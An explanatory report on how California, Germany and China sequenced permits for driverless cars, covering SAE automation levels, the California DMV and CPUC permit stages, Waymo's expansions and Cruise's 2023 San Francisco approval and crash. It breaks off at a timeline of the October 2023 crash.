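# How driverless car rules were sequenced in California, Germany and China, and what that implies for phased deployment of advanced AI

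## What staged permission is and who regulates driverless cars

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do the whole driving task within stated limits, with no human watching the road. By 2026 such cars carried paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Governments have mostly allowed them through staged permission, in which a company tests with a trained person at the wheel, then without one, then sells rides, then runs more cars over a wider area. The rationale is that nobody can show on paper that a new driving system is safe, so the public is exposed to it gradually while an authority keeps the power to stop it.

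A stage is a period in which a company may use its vehicles only in certain ways. A gate is the set of conditions it must meet to move to the next stage. Exposure is how much contact the public has had with the system by a given date, measured in vehicles, miles or trips. Learner drivers go through a similar process, in which the months with a parent in the passenger seat are a stage, the driving test is a gate, and the hours spent in traffic are exposure.

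It matters whether regulators measure exposure in miles or in vehicles. California sets its gates in test miles, 50,000 per phase for ordinary cars, and also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The main federal exemption for unconventional vehicles instead limits the number of cars, to at most 2,500 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). A cap on vehicles can still leave a lot of exposure, because a robotaxi that works day and night meets far more people than a private car that sits parked.

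### Levels, limits and the people who help

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive wherever a human could, which nobody yet sells). Most disputes over permits concern the middle levels.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct it. With lane centering and adaptive cruise control combined, for example, the driver brakes if the car gets too close to the truck ahead. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in set conditions, but the person must take over on request, with at least several seconds' notice. A traffic-jam feature, for example, drives along a packed freeway and hands back control when the traffic clears. At Level 4, nobody needs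 to take over as long as the car stays within its limits. Examples include a robotaxi carrying passengers and a car that drops a shopper at a garage entrance, parks itself and returns when called. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers the hardware and software at Level 3 and above.

Using these levels as law poses a problem because SAE International describes them as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and the manufacturer decides which level its own product has. California's permits start at Level 3, so a company that calls its system Level 2 stays outside every stage, whatever the car can do. But the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing half of the rules adopted in April 2026, lets the department look beyond the company's label and consider company demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage.

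A Level 3 or Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its maker designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a truck that hauls parts from a port to a warehouse 30 miles away, on fixed roads and only in daylight. Many new permissions for driverless fleets just widen this domain, for example to another county or a faster kind of road.

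Humans stay involved in two main ways. During early testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and can take control immediately. Later, when the driver's seat is empty, the company relies on remote assistance, in which a worker advises the car but does not drive it. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, a worker in an office might look through the cameras, see that it is an empty bag, and tell the car to carry on. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance in real time is a remote driver, which the California rules define separately.

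When a trip cannot continue, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, a robotaxi with a computer fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. But SAE also accepts a stop in the lane of travel, so a car that stops in front of a fire engine can still meet the definition.

### Approving before sale, or checking afterwards

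*Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, compares two approaches to car regulation that predate driverless cars. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone sells it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the standards and sells it, and the authority checks afterwards.

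The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal car-safety agency, and its 2013 *OVSC Mission* describes how its compliance office checks cars. NHTSA does not approve cars in advance. Each year it buys some new cars from dealers and pays outside laboratories to test them. If a car seems to fail, the maker may examine and challenge the results. The agency can then open an investigation and press for a recall, which is a formal filing that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a standard, together with a remedy. If the maker still refuses, the agency holds a public hearing before making a final decision. NHTSA can also act against an unreasonable safety risk where no specific standard applies, and this power matters most for driving software. The Congressional Research Service says investigations usually take 4 to 18 months, though the remedy for a driverless car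 may be a software update sent over the air.

Under self-certification, a maker can certify a car only against standards that exist, and the federal ones deal with things like brakes, mirrors and seat belts. ETSC lists no American requirement for automated driving systems, only a voluntary scheme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025. So a company can add driving software to an ordinary car and let it drive without federal permission, but it needs an exemption if it takes out the steering wheel. The federal rules cover the car's physical design but not how well it drives, and most Level 4 fleets have avoided needing an exemption by keeping the controls.

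Type approval has the opposite problem, since an authority cannot approve a design until someone has specified what to test. According to *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the European system had no requirements for autonomous vehicles until 2022. Germany had already written its own law by then.

### Who decides what

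Two state agencies regulate driverless cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses hired transport, decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. Changes to the DMV's rules do not alter the CPUC's. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the DMV's April 2026 overhaul did not change the CPUC's requirements.

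A letter to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the DMV divide responsibility. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff approved passenger service across a larger territory that the DMV had already cleared in November 2025. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026 and received approval in August. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and that cities should have a say in whether the service comes at all. Staff put both objections outside their review without assessing their merits, because safe operation on the road was the DMV's responsibility and local control was a policy matter for a separate rulemaking.

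California cities have no veto, but in 2026 local officials gained the power to declare an area off limits during an emergency. The company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and can require recalls, while the states license drivers and write traffic and insurance law. A state may not set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. Because the federal standards say so little about driving by software, the states had room to create their own stages of permission. By February 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would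 override state and local bans on driverless passenger cars, but in its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* the Eno Center for Transportation considered the bill unlikely to pass in the current session. Since 2021, companies have also had to report to NHTSA qualifying crashes in which the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

Germany approves the vehicle and its operating area separately. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle. The relevant state authority then approves the area where it will run, or Autobahn GmbH does so for the motorways it manages. The vehicle then goes through ordinary registration, with proof of insurance. The KBA approves trials itself after consulting local authorities. German law also requires a technical supervisor, a human role that California law does not have in the same form. The supervisor need not watch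 the car constantly, but must be able to switch off the autonomous function or approve a manoeuvre when the system requests it.

China divides powers between ministries and cities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which car models manufacturers may sell, so China, too, requires approval before sale. The Ministry of Public Security handles number plates and traffic law, and the Ministry of Transport oversees commercial transport. For road tests, national rules set the outline, while local governments choose the roads and decide which companies may test. A developer therefore needs permission from each city, and a city government that wants a driverless industry can move much faster than its neighbours. Shenzhen, for example, passed its own regulation in 2022.

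### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

Justia's *California Code of Regulations* gives the effective dates of California's early testing rules, and NHTSA's report to Congress (2026) covers the 2025 federal exemption.

| Date | System | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | California | Legislature passes SB 1298, the basis of the later rules |
| Sept 2014 | California | First testing rules take effect |
| 2017 | Germany | Road Traffic Act admits Level 3 |
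| Apr 2018 | California | Amended DMV rules open testing and deployment without a driver |
| May 2018 | California | CPUC allows passenger pilots without fares |
| 2018 | China | Ministries issue national trial rules for road tests |
| Feb 2020 | US federal | NHTSA exempts Nuro's low-speed delivery vehicle |
| Nov 2020 | California | CPUC sets terms for paid rides |
| 2021 | US federal | NHTSA orders crash reporting |
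| July 2021 | Germany | Level 4 act takes effect |
| Sept 2021 | China | Revised national rules add demonstration services |
| July 2022 | Germany | Ordinance with the technical detail takes effect |
| Aug 2022 | China | Shenzhen's regulation takes effect |
| Aug 2023 | California | CPUC approves paid driverless service by Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco |
| Oct 2023 | California | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
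| Nov 2023 | China | Four ministries open a national pilot for Levels 3 and 4 |
| Aug 2025 | US federal | NHTSA opens demonstration exemptions to American-built vehicles; Zoox gets the first |
| Dec 2025 | China | Industry ministry admits the first two Level 3 models |
| Mar 2026 | US federal | NHTSA seeks comments on a further Zoox exemption request |
| Apr 2026 | California | DMV adopts new rules, which also admit heavy trucks |
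| Aug 2026 | California | CPUC approves Waymo's service in a larger territory |

### How to tell early from late

A country can have a full set of permits and still learn nothing from them, so staged permission should be judged by what the country learned at each stage and when.

A stage surfaces a problem early only if the problem appears while exposure is small, reaches the regulator quickly and changes what the company may do. If twenty test cars reveal a fault, the stage has still failed if the company keeps it quiet, and just as badly if the regulator hears of it but lets the fleet grow anyway.

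A stage delays scrutiny if someone could have examined a problem during that stage but left it until exposure was large. Almost every failure looks foreseeable afterwards, so better evidence that a problem could have been examined earlier is a warning already on record or a test that engineers already knew how to run. Some problems that appear only at scale can be examined before then. For example, a car might stop where it is when it loses contact with its remote assistants. A tow truck can deal with one stopped car, but five hundred stopping in the same minute would be an emergency for the city. A test fleet of ten will never produce that emergency on the road, but a desk exercise could simulate it. The California DMV now asks companies to describe how they test their incident plans, and its examples include simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises.

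None of the four systems has an official line between small and large exposure, so it helps to compare each stage with what the next would add. A few dozen cars in one district is a small exposure if the next permit covers a whole region. A stage without bad crashes is weak evidence of safety, because bad crashes are too rare for modest test mileage to show much about how often they happen, and because software updates change the system being tested.

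In a third outcome, nobody learns much because few vehicles run. The approval process may be so slow or demanding that companies stay away, or the product may not be ready. The record then contains hardly any incidents. The rules may well have kept people safe, but they have produced little knowledge about what happens when the fleet grows. Germany may be an example. In June 2024, almost three years after its Level 4 act took effect, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport counted 91 systems with trial approval, only about ten of them at Level 4. Another may be the US federal exemption capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, which NHTSA had granted to one automated-vehicle company by March 2026.

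## California's sequence of permits, 2012 to 2026

The California DMV's rules prohibit running a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as section 38750 of the Vehicle Code and the department's own regulations allow. The legislature added that section in 2012 through SB 1298 and told the DMV to adopt whatever requirements it judged necessary for safe operation. The DMV therefore wrote each exception to the ban and also judged the companies that applied for it.

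### Testing with a driver

The first exception took effect in September 2014 and allowed testing with a trained driver at the wheel. A company had to show that it could pay for any damage, through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds. The DMV judged the application but did not choose the roads. According to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling on passenger service, a permit for testing with a driver covers the whole state, and the DMV publishes only the names of the companies that hold one. This arrangement is defensible while a human driver is the main protection, though residents cannot look up whether they live on a test route.

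A lot then depends on how well the driver pays attention. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes, the California DMV says the driver must watch the road, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system reacts to its surroundings.

Companies reported their collisions and, once a year, their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode, usually because the test driver takes over. Dividing test miles by disengagements gives a single number for each company, which makes it tempting to rank them.

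The ranking means very little. Suppose two companies test on the same street. One tells its drivers to take over whenever a child stands near the curb, and the other tells them to wait until the car makes a mistake. The first company will report far more disengagements, although its testing is safer for the child. A company can also improve its number by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by testing on easier roads. The number loses most of its meaning once there is no driver on board to take over.

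In 2026 the DMV dropped disengagement reports, writing that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. For those reports, companies had to count every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. They now report only cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. Commenters had asked for this narrower measure, partly to avoid having to report harmless events.

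The new measure removes a lot of noise, but it may also leave out useful information. A system can misjudge a cyclist while every component works as designed, and a company could argue that this was not a malfunction. The DMV now also collects reports of hard braking, which should catch some of these cases, but not those where the driver steps in early and gently.

### Taking the driver out

In April 2018 the DMV opened two further stages, driverless testing and deployment. Deployment begins when members of the public use the vehicles, or when the company sells, leases or charges for them. Until then, even a completely driverless car is still in testing.

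For driverless testing, a company needed a link to a remote operator and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. For deployment, it had to specify the operational design domain and certify that its cars could not drive themselves outside it. The cars also carry a recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

The DMV issues a deployment permit once it has all the required information and is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Covington points out that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so the department has wide discretion at the stage when the public starts riding.

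Until 2026 the DMV exercised its discretion over permits without requiring companies to drive a minimum number of test miles or submit a safety case, though both requirements now look basic. It approved all of Waymo's expansions up to November 2025 on those older terms, as well as Cruise's permits, which it suspended in October 2023.

CPUC's 2025 draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle* lists only three companies with deployment permits, thirteen years after the statute. Waymo ran robotaxis, Nuro ran delivery vehicles, and Mercedes-Benz sold a limited Level 3 system to private buyers. Level 2 systems need no such permit, so Tesla's driver assistance was not on the list.

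### Permission to carry passengers

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission, which added its own stages to the DMV's. In May 2018 the commission created two pilot programs, one with a driver and one without, in which companies could carry passengers but not charge them. It required a 30-day attestation because it wanted fleets to have driven on California roads before they took passengers. If a driverless pilot changed its operating domain, the company had to tell the commission within one business day.

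The November 2020 decision allowed companies to charge fares for driverless rides. To do so, a company must hold the DMV's deployment permit, insure the cars and write a Passenger Safety Plan explaining how it will protect riders when nobody is at the wheel. The plan covers hostile people inside or outside the car, helping passengers find the right vehicle, complaints, calls for help during a ride, and access for people with disabilities. If strangers will share the car, the plan must also address assault and harassment.

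The five commissioners vote on a company's first application for driverless service. After that, a company must submit a revised plan for any change that would "materially affect" the existing one. Staff decide on the revision through a technical check of whether the request falls within what the commission has already authorized. In 2025 the commission listed the meaning of "materially affect" among the issues to clarify, five years after making the phrase part of the approval process.

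| Stage | Who decides | What the company must show | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver, 2014 | DMV | A trained test driver; means to pay for damage | Collisions; disengagements until 2026 |
| Driverless testing, 2018 | DMV | Operating domain; remote link; plan for police and firefighters | Collisions; disengagements until 2026 |
| Deployment, 2018 | DMV | Cars that cannot drive themselves outside the domain; no unreasonable risk | Changes to the domain, for prior approval |
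| Free passenger pilots, 2018 | CPUC | DMV permit; 30-day attestation | Trip and incident data; driverless pilots also report domain changes |
| Paid driverless rides, 2020 | CPUC commissioners, then staff for changes | DMV deployment permit; insurance; Passenger Safety Plan | Trip and incident data |

On May 25, 2023, before any company had approval to sell driverless rides across San Francisco, commission staff proposed requiring more detailed data reports. The commission adopted the proposal, with changes, in November 2024. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires more detail on incidents and stoppages, the events city officials had complained about most. Companies must also send collision reports to the commission and NHTSA at the same time, within a day of the crash, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless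 reporting detail requirements*.

So the commission widened paid service in August 2023 and settled the more detailed reporting rules fifteen months later. It let exposure grow before requiring companies to report the information its staff had already proposed collecting. It did collect data in the meantime, and adopting the staff's proposal first would not necessarily have changed the vote.

### Waymo's four approvals

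The California Public Utilities Commission's August 2026 letter describes how Waymo went through both agencies four times. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the dates in the letter.

| Territory | DMV approval | Waymo applies to CPUC | CPUC approval | DMV to CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Not given | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 days from application |
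| Parts of Los Angeles; more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Jan 11, 2024 | Jan 19, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 | 50 days |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | Mar 17, 2025 | Mar 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 63 days |
| More of Northern and Southern California; the Ojai vehicle | Nov 21, 2025 | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 266 days |

The second and third rounds went quickly. Waymo applied to the commission about a week after each DMV approval, and staff took roughly six to eight weeks to decide. Opponents of the Los Angeles expansion asked the commissioners to review the staff's approval, and the commissioners upheld it on June 20, 2024.

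The fourth took more than four times as long as the third, partly because Waymo waited 68 days before applying. On May 1, after having the application for 93 days, staff asked for more information about how Waymo stops children from riding alone and how it protects riders during a major disruption. Waymo answered in two weeks. A short period for protests closed on May 28, and staff approved the service 78 days later.

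In the meantime, Waymo had the DMV's permission to deploy its cars in the new territory but could not sell driverless rides there. That gave the state nearly nine extra months before exposure grew. Staff got more information from Waymo in that time, but they assessed whether the plan was complete under the 2020 decision and did not reassess how the cars drive.

The DMV, the agency responsible for road safety, approved the new territory in November 2025. The next month, stopped Waymo cars caused trouble on San Francisco's streets during a power outage, and San Diego's transit agency cited the episode when it protested against the expansion. This evidence came too late for the DMV's review but before the commission's decision. The commission's question about disruptions shows that its staff had noticed the problem, but they could ask about it only as a matter of passenger safety, and a blocked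 trolley mostly affects people who are not in the car.

### Which objections count

Anyone may protest one of these applications within 20 days, but only on certain grounds. A protester can argue that the company gave improper notice, that the request would break a law or a commission order, that the application contains material errors or omissions, or that the matter is already before the commission or needs a formal hearing. A protester can also argue that the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, unless that would reopen something the commission has already decided. If the request follows the commission's existing rules, a protester cannot object to the policy behind those rules.

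San Diego's transit agency raised concerns about trolley tracks and local control, and argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade. A taxicab advisory committee added that drivers would lose their jobs. Waymo replied that neither protester disputed the completeness of its application or the adequacy of its plan. It also argued that the commission had already rejected a local veto in 2020 to avoid a patchwork of city rules. Staff found that neither protester had stated proper grounds.

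One sound reason to work this way is that if every expansion reopened the question of whether robotaxis should exist, a company could never rely on the rules, and a well-organized taxi lobby could stall a safe service indefinitely. The commission also has no obvious expertise in judging whether a car can recognize a trolley crossing.

The drawback is that an objection about road safety can go to the wrong agency, too late. A transit agency worried about its tracks must persuade the DMV, preferably before the DMV approves the territory. The commission is the natural place to complain because it publishes the application and sets a deadline for protests, but by then the DMV has already ruled on road safety. The DMV can still take up the complaint, but it then has to restrict a permit it has already granted.

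San Francisco challenged the commission's August 2023 approval of Waymo in court, but the state Court of Appeal ruled against the city in 2025 in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. The commission continued to handle later expansions under the same 2020 decision.

In November 2026, three months after the commission approved service in the new territory, local transportation officials in San Diego again called for more local control (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). This time they could cite an incident at a trolley station and the ban on Waymo cars on California freeways.

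### The rules of April 2026

The DMV spent a year rewriting its permit stages and held three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026. Under the rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, companies must go through the stages in order and drive a minimum distance before moving from one to the next.

A light vehicle needs 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before it can carry the public with no driver. A heavy truck needs 500,000 at each stage. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 test miles before a company can apply to deploy them. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they give California the same reports, so at least 200,000 of the million miles must be driven in California.

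The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to spread these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". That phrase may matter more than the mileage, because without it a company could do all its testing on wide suburban roads and then apply to run downtown. The DMV and the company may still disagree about how even the spread has to be. Driving 50,000 miles also can't prove much about rare crashes.

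The safety case requires a different kind of evidence. It must cover component failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as intended, machine learning risks, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. Covington counts 14 areas that the DMV wants covered. The DMV evaluates the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts. This goes well beyond federal practice. NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve them and has mostly received high-level descriptions.

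The DMV asks only for a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which explains how the evidence supports the claims, rather than the full evidence, which can be highly technical and very long. It also names no single standard that a company must meet, since none covers automated driving as a whole. Both choices are practical for a motor vehicle department, and the rules let the DMV demand more information. But a reviewer who sees a claim such as "the system detects pedestrians reliably at night" may have to ask for the test results behind it, and has to know enough to ask.

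A company must apply for a permit amendment to make any of seven kinds of change, such as entering a new area or changing the level of automation or the days of operation. It must then submit an updated safety case, which can draw on simulation as well as road tests, and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. Fifty test cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish the 25,000 miles in five days, so the mileage is a small obstacle for a large company. The updated safety case is the requirement that could delay an expansion.

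The DMV gave way on some points. It dropped a proposal that truck companies list every local road they would use, after the companies objected that the lists would be burdensome to maintain as fleets grew. Trucks still may not use roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and fueling stations. The DMV also kept the term of testing permits at two years, and a new term begins each time it approves a change to a driverless testing permit. A company that keeps expanding its tests might therefore go many years without an ordinary renewal, though the DMV reviews each change.

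### What the DMV can do after the permit

The 2026 rules also cover cars already on the road, with reporting requirements much better suited to driverless fleets. Companies must report immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to move it. They must also report miles driven, which are needed to judge whether twenty stuck cars in a month is a lot. Some reports are monthly and others quarterly, so the DMV can spot a trend well before a company's next application.

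Police have been able to send manufacturers notices of noncompliance since July 1, 2026, and a manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Before that, an officer who pulled over an empty car had no driver to cite. The DMV can also send notices and require companies to provide information about violations, unpermitted driving or risky behavior.

Emergency workers have gained the most. Companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car manually. When local officials close an area by electronic message, the two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to its fleet. A car may take longer to leave, and one that has lost contact may not leave at all. In October 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a further rule that penalizes companies whose vehicles block emergency crews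 for more than 30 minutes.

The 2026 rules expressly authorize the DMV to restrict a company's operations under an existing permit without shutting them down. It may cap the size of the fleet, or limit where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. The department could already set narrow limits at the start, because it approved the locations, hours, speeds and weather conditions in a driverless permit. It could also suspend or revoke a permit afterwards, as it did with Cruise.

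Being able to impose narrower restrictions should make the DMV quicker to act. If it could respond to a fault in heavy rain only by taking every car off the road, it would want to be very sure first and would probably wait for more incidents. It needs much less certainty to ban driving in heavy rain, and the fleet can keep producing data in dry weather.

The rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, have promised to sue, and that leading state and federal politicians want to overturn them. Some of the design requirements, such as a visual indicator that the automated system is engaged, may also conflict with federal authority over vehicle design.

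### The commission's proposed changes

The Public Utilities Commission is rewriting its half of the permit system in proceeding R.25-08-013. It also sends policy objections there instead of hearing them in individual applications. The agenda includes rides dispatched through another company's app, privately owned cars used as taxis, shared rides and children traveling alone.

On September 4, 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a first set of changes, called Track 1A. The proposal has no legal force until the commission approves it, and the commission could vote as early as October 8. As of early December, it was unclear whether it had voted.

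Track 1A would keep the order of the stages but let driverless pilots serve airports if the airport agrees in writing and the company explains how it will handle the risks to passengers there. Airport service is now allowed only at the later deployment stage. The change would give airports a veto, which cities have requested but not received. Companies in driverless pilots, and those that sell rides with a safety driver on board, would also have to publish a map of where they operate and the hours, speeds, road types and weather conditions in which they do so.

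A larger question is who decides when a suspended company may carry passengers again. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, the commission's permission is suspended too. The 2018 decision then requires the commission to find that it is safe to resume pilot service. The 2020 decision on paid service says only that the permission stays suspended until the DMV restores its permit. Baker proposes that the company show staff it has fixed the cause. Staff could then restore the permission themselves or refer a difficult case to the commissioners. San Francisco's transportation agency and its airport wanted staff to have this power only for pilots with a driver, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading the commission or customers. The draft is slightly inconsistent, because its order covers all companies but one of its legal conclusions mentions only pilots and service with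 a safety driver.

Baker also sided with Waymo and Zoox on expansions. They argued that a company already carrying passengers should not have to give a new 30-day attestation when its operating domain changes, because the attestation is meant to ensure that a fleet has some experience on the road. Los Angeles's transportation department wanted a new attestation for certain changes, such as adding a new type of road like a freeway. The city has the better argument. A company may have driven millions of miles on city streets and still know little about how its cars behave at 65 miles an hour, when a car can't safely stop in its lane if it meets a situation it can't handle.

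## Cruise in San Francisco: approval in August 2023, suspension in October

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors bought in 2016, went through California's permit process under the rules in force before 2026. While its paid service was still small, San Francisco officials noticed that its cars kept stopping in front of buses and fire engines, but the commission had no rule that made those incidents count in its permit decisions. Then, in October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman along the street. Nobody had seen that fault before, and the regulators depended on Cruise to tell them about it.

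### Thirty cars at night

Cruise began carrying passengers without a driver in September 2021 and began charging them in June 2022. The CPUC's first permit for paid rides limited Cruise to 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog.

However, the limits applied only to paid driverless rides. By the summer of 2023, Cruise could also give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour (CPUC, 2023). So the public encountered many more driverless cars than the paid permit suggests, and the city's complaints are about all of them.

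Those complaints started early, with 911 callers reporting 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's, between May 29 and December 31, 2022. *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023) describes a Cruise car that obstructed a fire vehicle on its way to a three-alarm fire, and another that drove over a hose in use at a fire. A car's wheels can catch an empty hose and sweep firefighters off their feet, while a full hose can burst and cut off the water.

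By August 7, 2023, fire department staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work, up from the 18 the city cited that spring in its comments on a draft approval. In June, the department renamed the form for these reports from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). The city's wider log, which included complaints from residents and transit workers, listed almost 600 incidents for the year to June 2023, with a sharp rise since March.

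These counts combine Cruise with Waymo and include only what people reported. Some of the rise also reflects growing fleets, and the city could not calculate a rate because it lacked the denominator. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the city's slides for an August 7 meeting with the commissioners, lists the number of unexpected stops as unknown because the companies did not disclose it.

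At that meeting the companies finally gave some figures. Cruise said it had sent staff to retrieve a car 177 times, with an average response time of 14 minutes. That count excludes every stop that ended without a retrieval, and Cruise did not explain when it started the clock. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later said a 15-minute traffic delay was small next to the public benefit. That may be true for a commuter, but a fire can double in size in one minute, and a tram stuck for 15 minutes can delay services across the city for hours.

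The fire department also complained about remote assistance. To move a car, someone had to telephone the company or talk to its staff through the car window, and most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners that her crews "cannot be paying attention to an autonomous vehicle when we've got ladders to throw".

### The vote of August 10

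Cruise had applied in December 2022 to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at all hours and at up to 35 miles an hour. The city asked the commission to keep paid driverless service out of downtown and peak hours for the time being, limit fleet growth to fixed increments, and require performance data to be published for 30 days before each expansion. Each expansion would then have depended on how the cars had performed. Commission staff ruled that these requests were policy objections and outside the permitted grounds for a protest, but discussed them anyway.

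On August 10, 2023, after six and a half hours of public comment, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to approve the Cruise and Waymo expansions (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). According to Mission Local, Commissioner John Reynolds had been Cruise's managing counsel from 2019 to 2021 and did not intend to recuse himself.

The commission's reasons for approval, set out in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), were better than its critics usually acknowledge. Cruise had reported five collisions under its paid driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. Letters of support came from 39 people and organizations, including national groups for blind people, whom driverless cars could give much more independence. The DMV had already cleared Cruise to operate throughout the city. The commission's 2020 decision set no performance threshold, so refusing approval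 on performance grounds would have meant applying an unannounced standard.

The commission was also right to reject San Francisco's argument that Cruise's rate of injury crashes was well above the average for human drivers. The city had extrapolated a rate per 100 million miles from four crashes in about 790,000 miles of driving. In three of the four, another vehicle had hit the Cruise car from behind, and in three there was a safety driver on board.

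But the commission did not treat thin evidence consistently. It called the same short record "good" when it favored Cruise. It called the city's reports of blocked fire crews "anecdotes", not robust enough to change the outcome, although firefighters had recorded many of them at the time. The reports were anecdotal largely because the commission had never required companies to count such events, and the reporting rule proposed in May was still unfinished. The commissioners acknowledged in the same document that minor incidents may be early signs of serious ones, but they approved the service with no limit on hours, area or fleet size beyond what the DMV had set.

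Reynolds conceded that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist, but said he believed the technology could make roads safer. That is a reasonable argument for letting a trial continue but a weaker one for removing the limits, since a fleet that grew in stages would also have produced data.

The limited stage mostly worked. It revealed the obstruction problem months before the vote, with nobody seriously hurt, and the city presented the evidence to the regulator. The approval review failed because staff checked whether the Passenger Safety Plan was complete and its strategies reasonable, and a plan can meet that standard while the cars keep stalling.

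### Eight days later

That weekend about ten Cruise cars stopped working on a busy street in the North Beach neighborhood, according to *Cruise Agrees to Reduce Driverless Car Fleet in San Francisco After Crash*, a news report reposted by Ohio State University. A few days later another drove into wet concrete. Late on August 17, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided at an intersection with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency with its lights and sirens on. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as non-severe. Cruise told Tech Brew (2023) that buildings had blocked its car's view of much of the crossing street.

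The next day, the DMV called for Cruise to halve its active fleet until the investigation was over and the company had made corrections. Hull (2023) reported this as an order, but the DMV's own statement, quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*, used the word "requested". Cruise, which had about 400 vehicles in the city, agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The night limit was still five times the size of the fleet that had started paid service fourteen months earlier.

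The request shows that a cap on fleet size was workable. The commission had declined to set one on August 10, partly because it considered the cars' technical ability the DMV's responsibility. The DMV obtained one eight days later by asking for it. Cruise evidently did not expect the cap to last, since it arranged for the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, to visit its offices on October 3 to discuss expanding the fleet.

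### The crash of October 2

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. She walked through the lane in front of a Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

Cruise commissioned two reports. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence of the crash from the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported on the company's dealings with officials. Cruise filed both reports with the commission in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

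| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is doing about 18 mph in the next lane |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car's software begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
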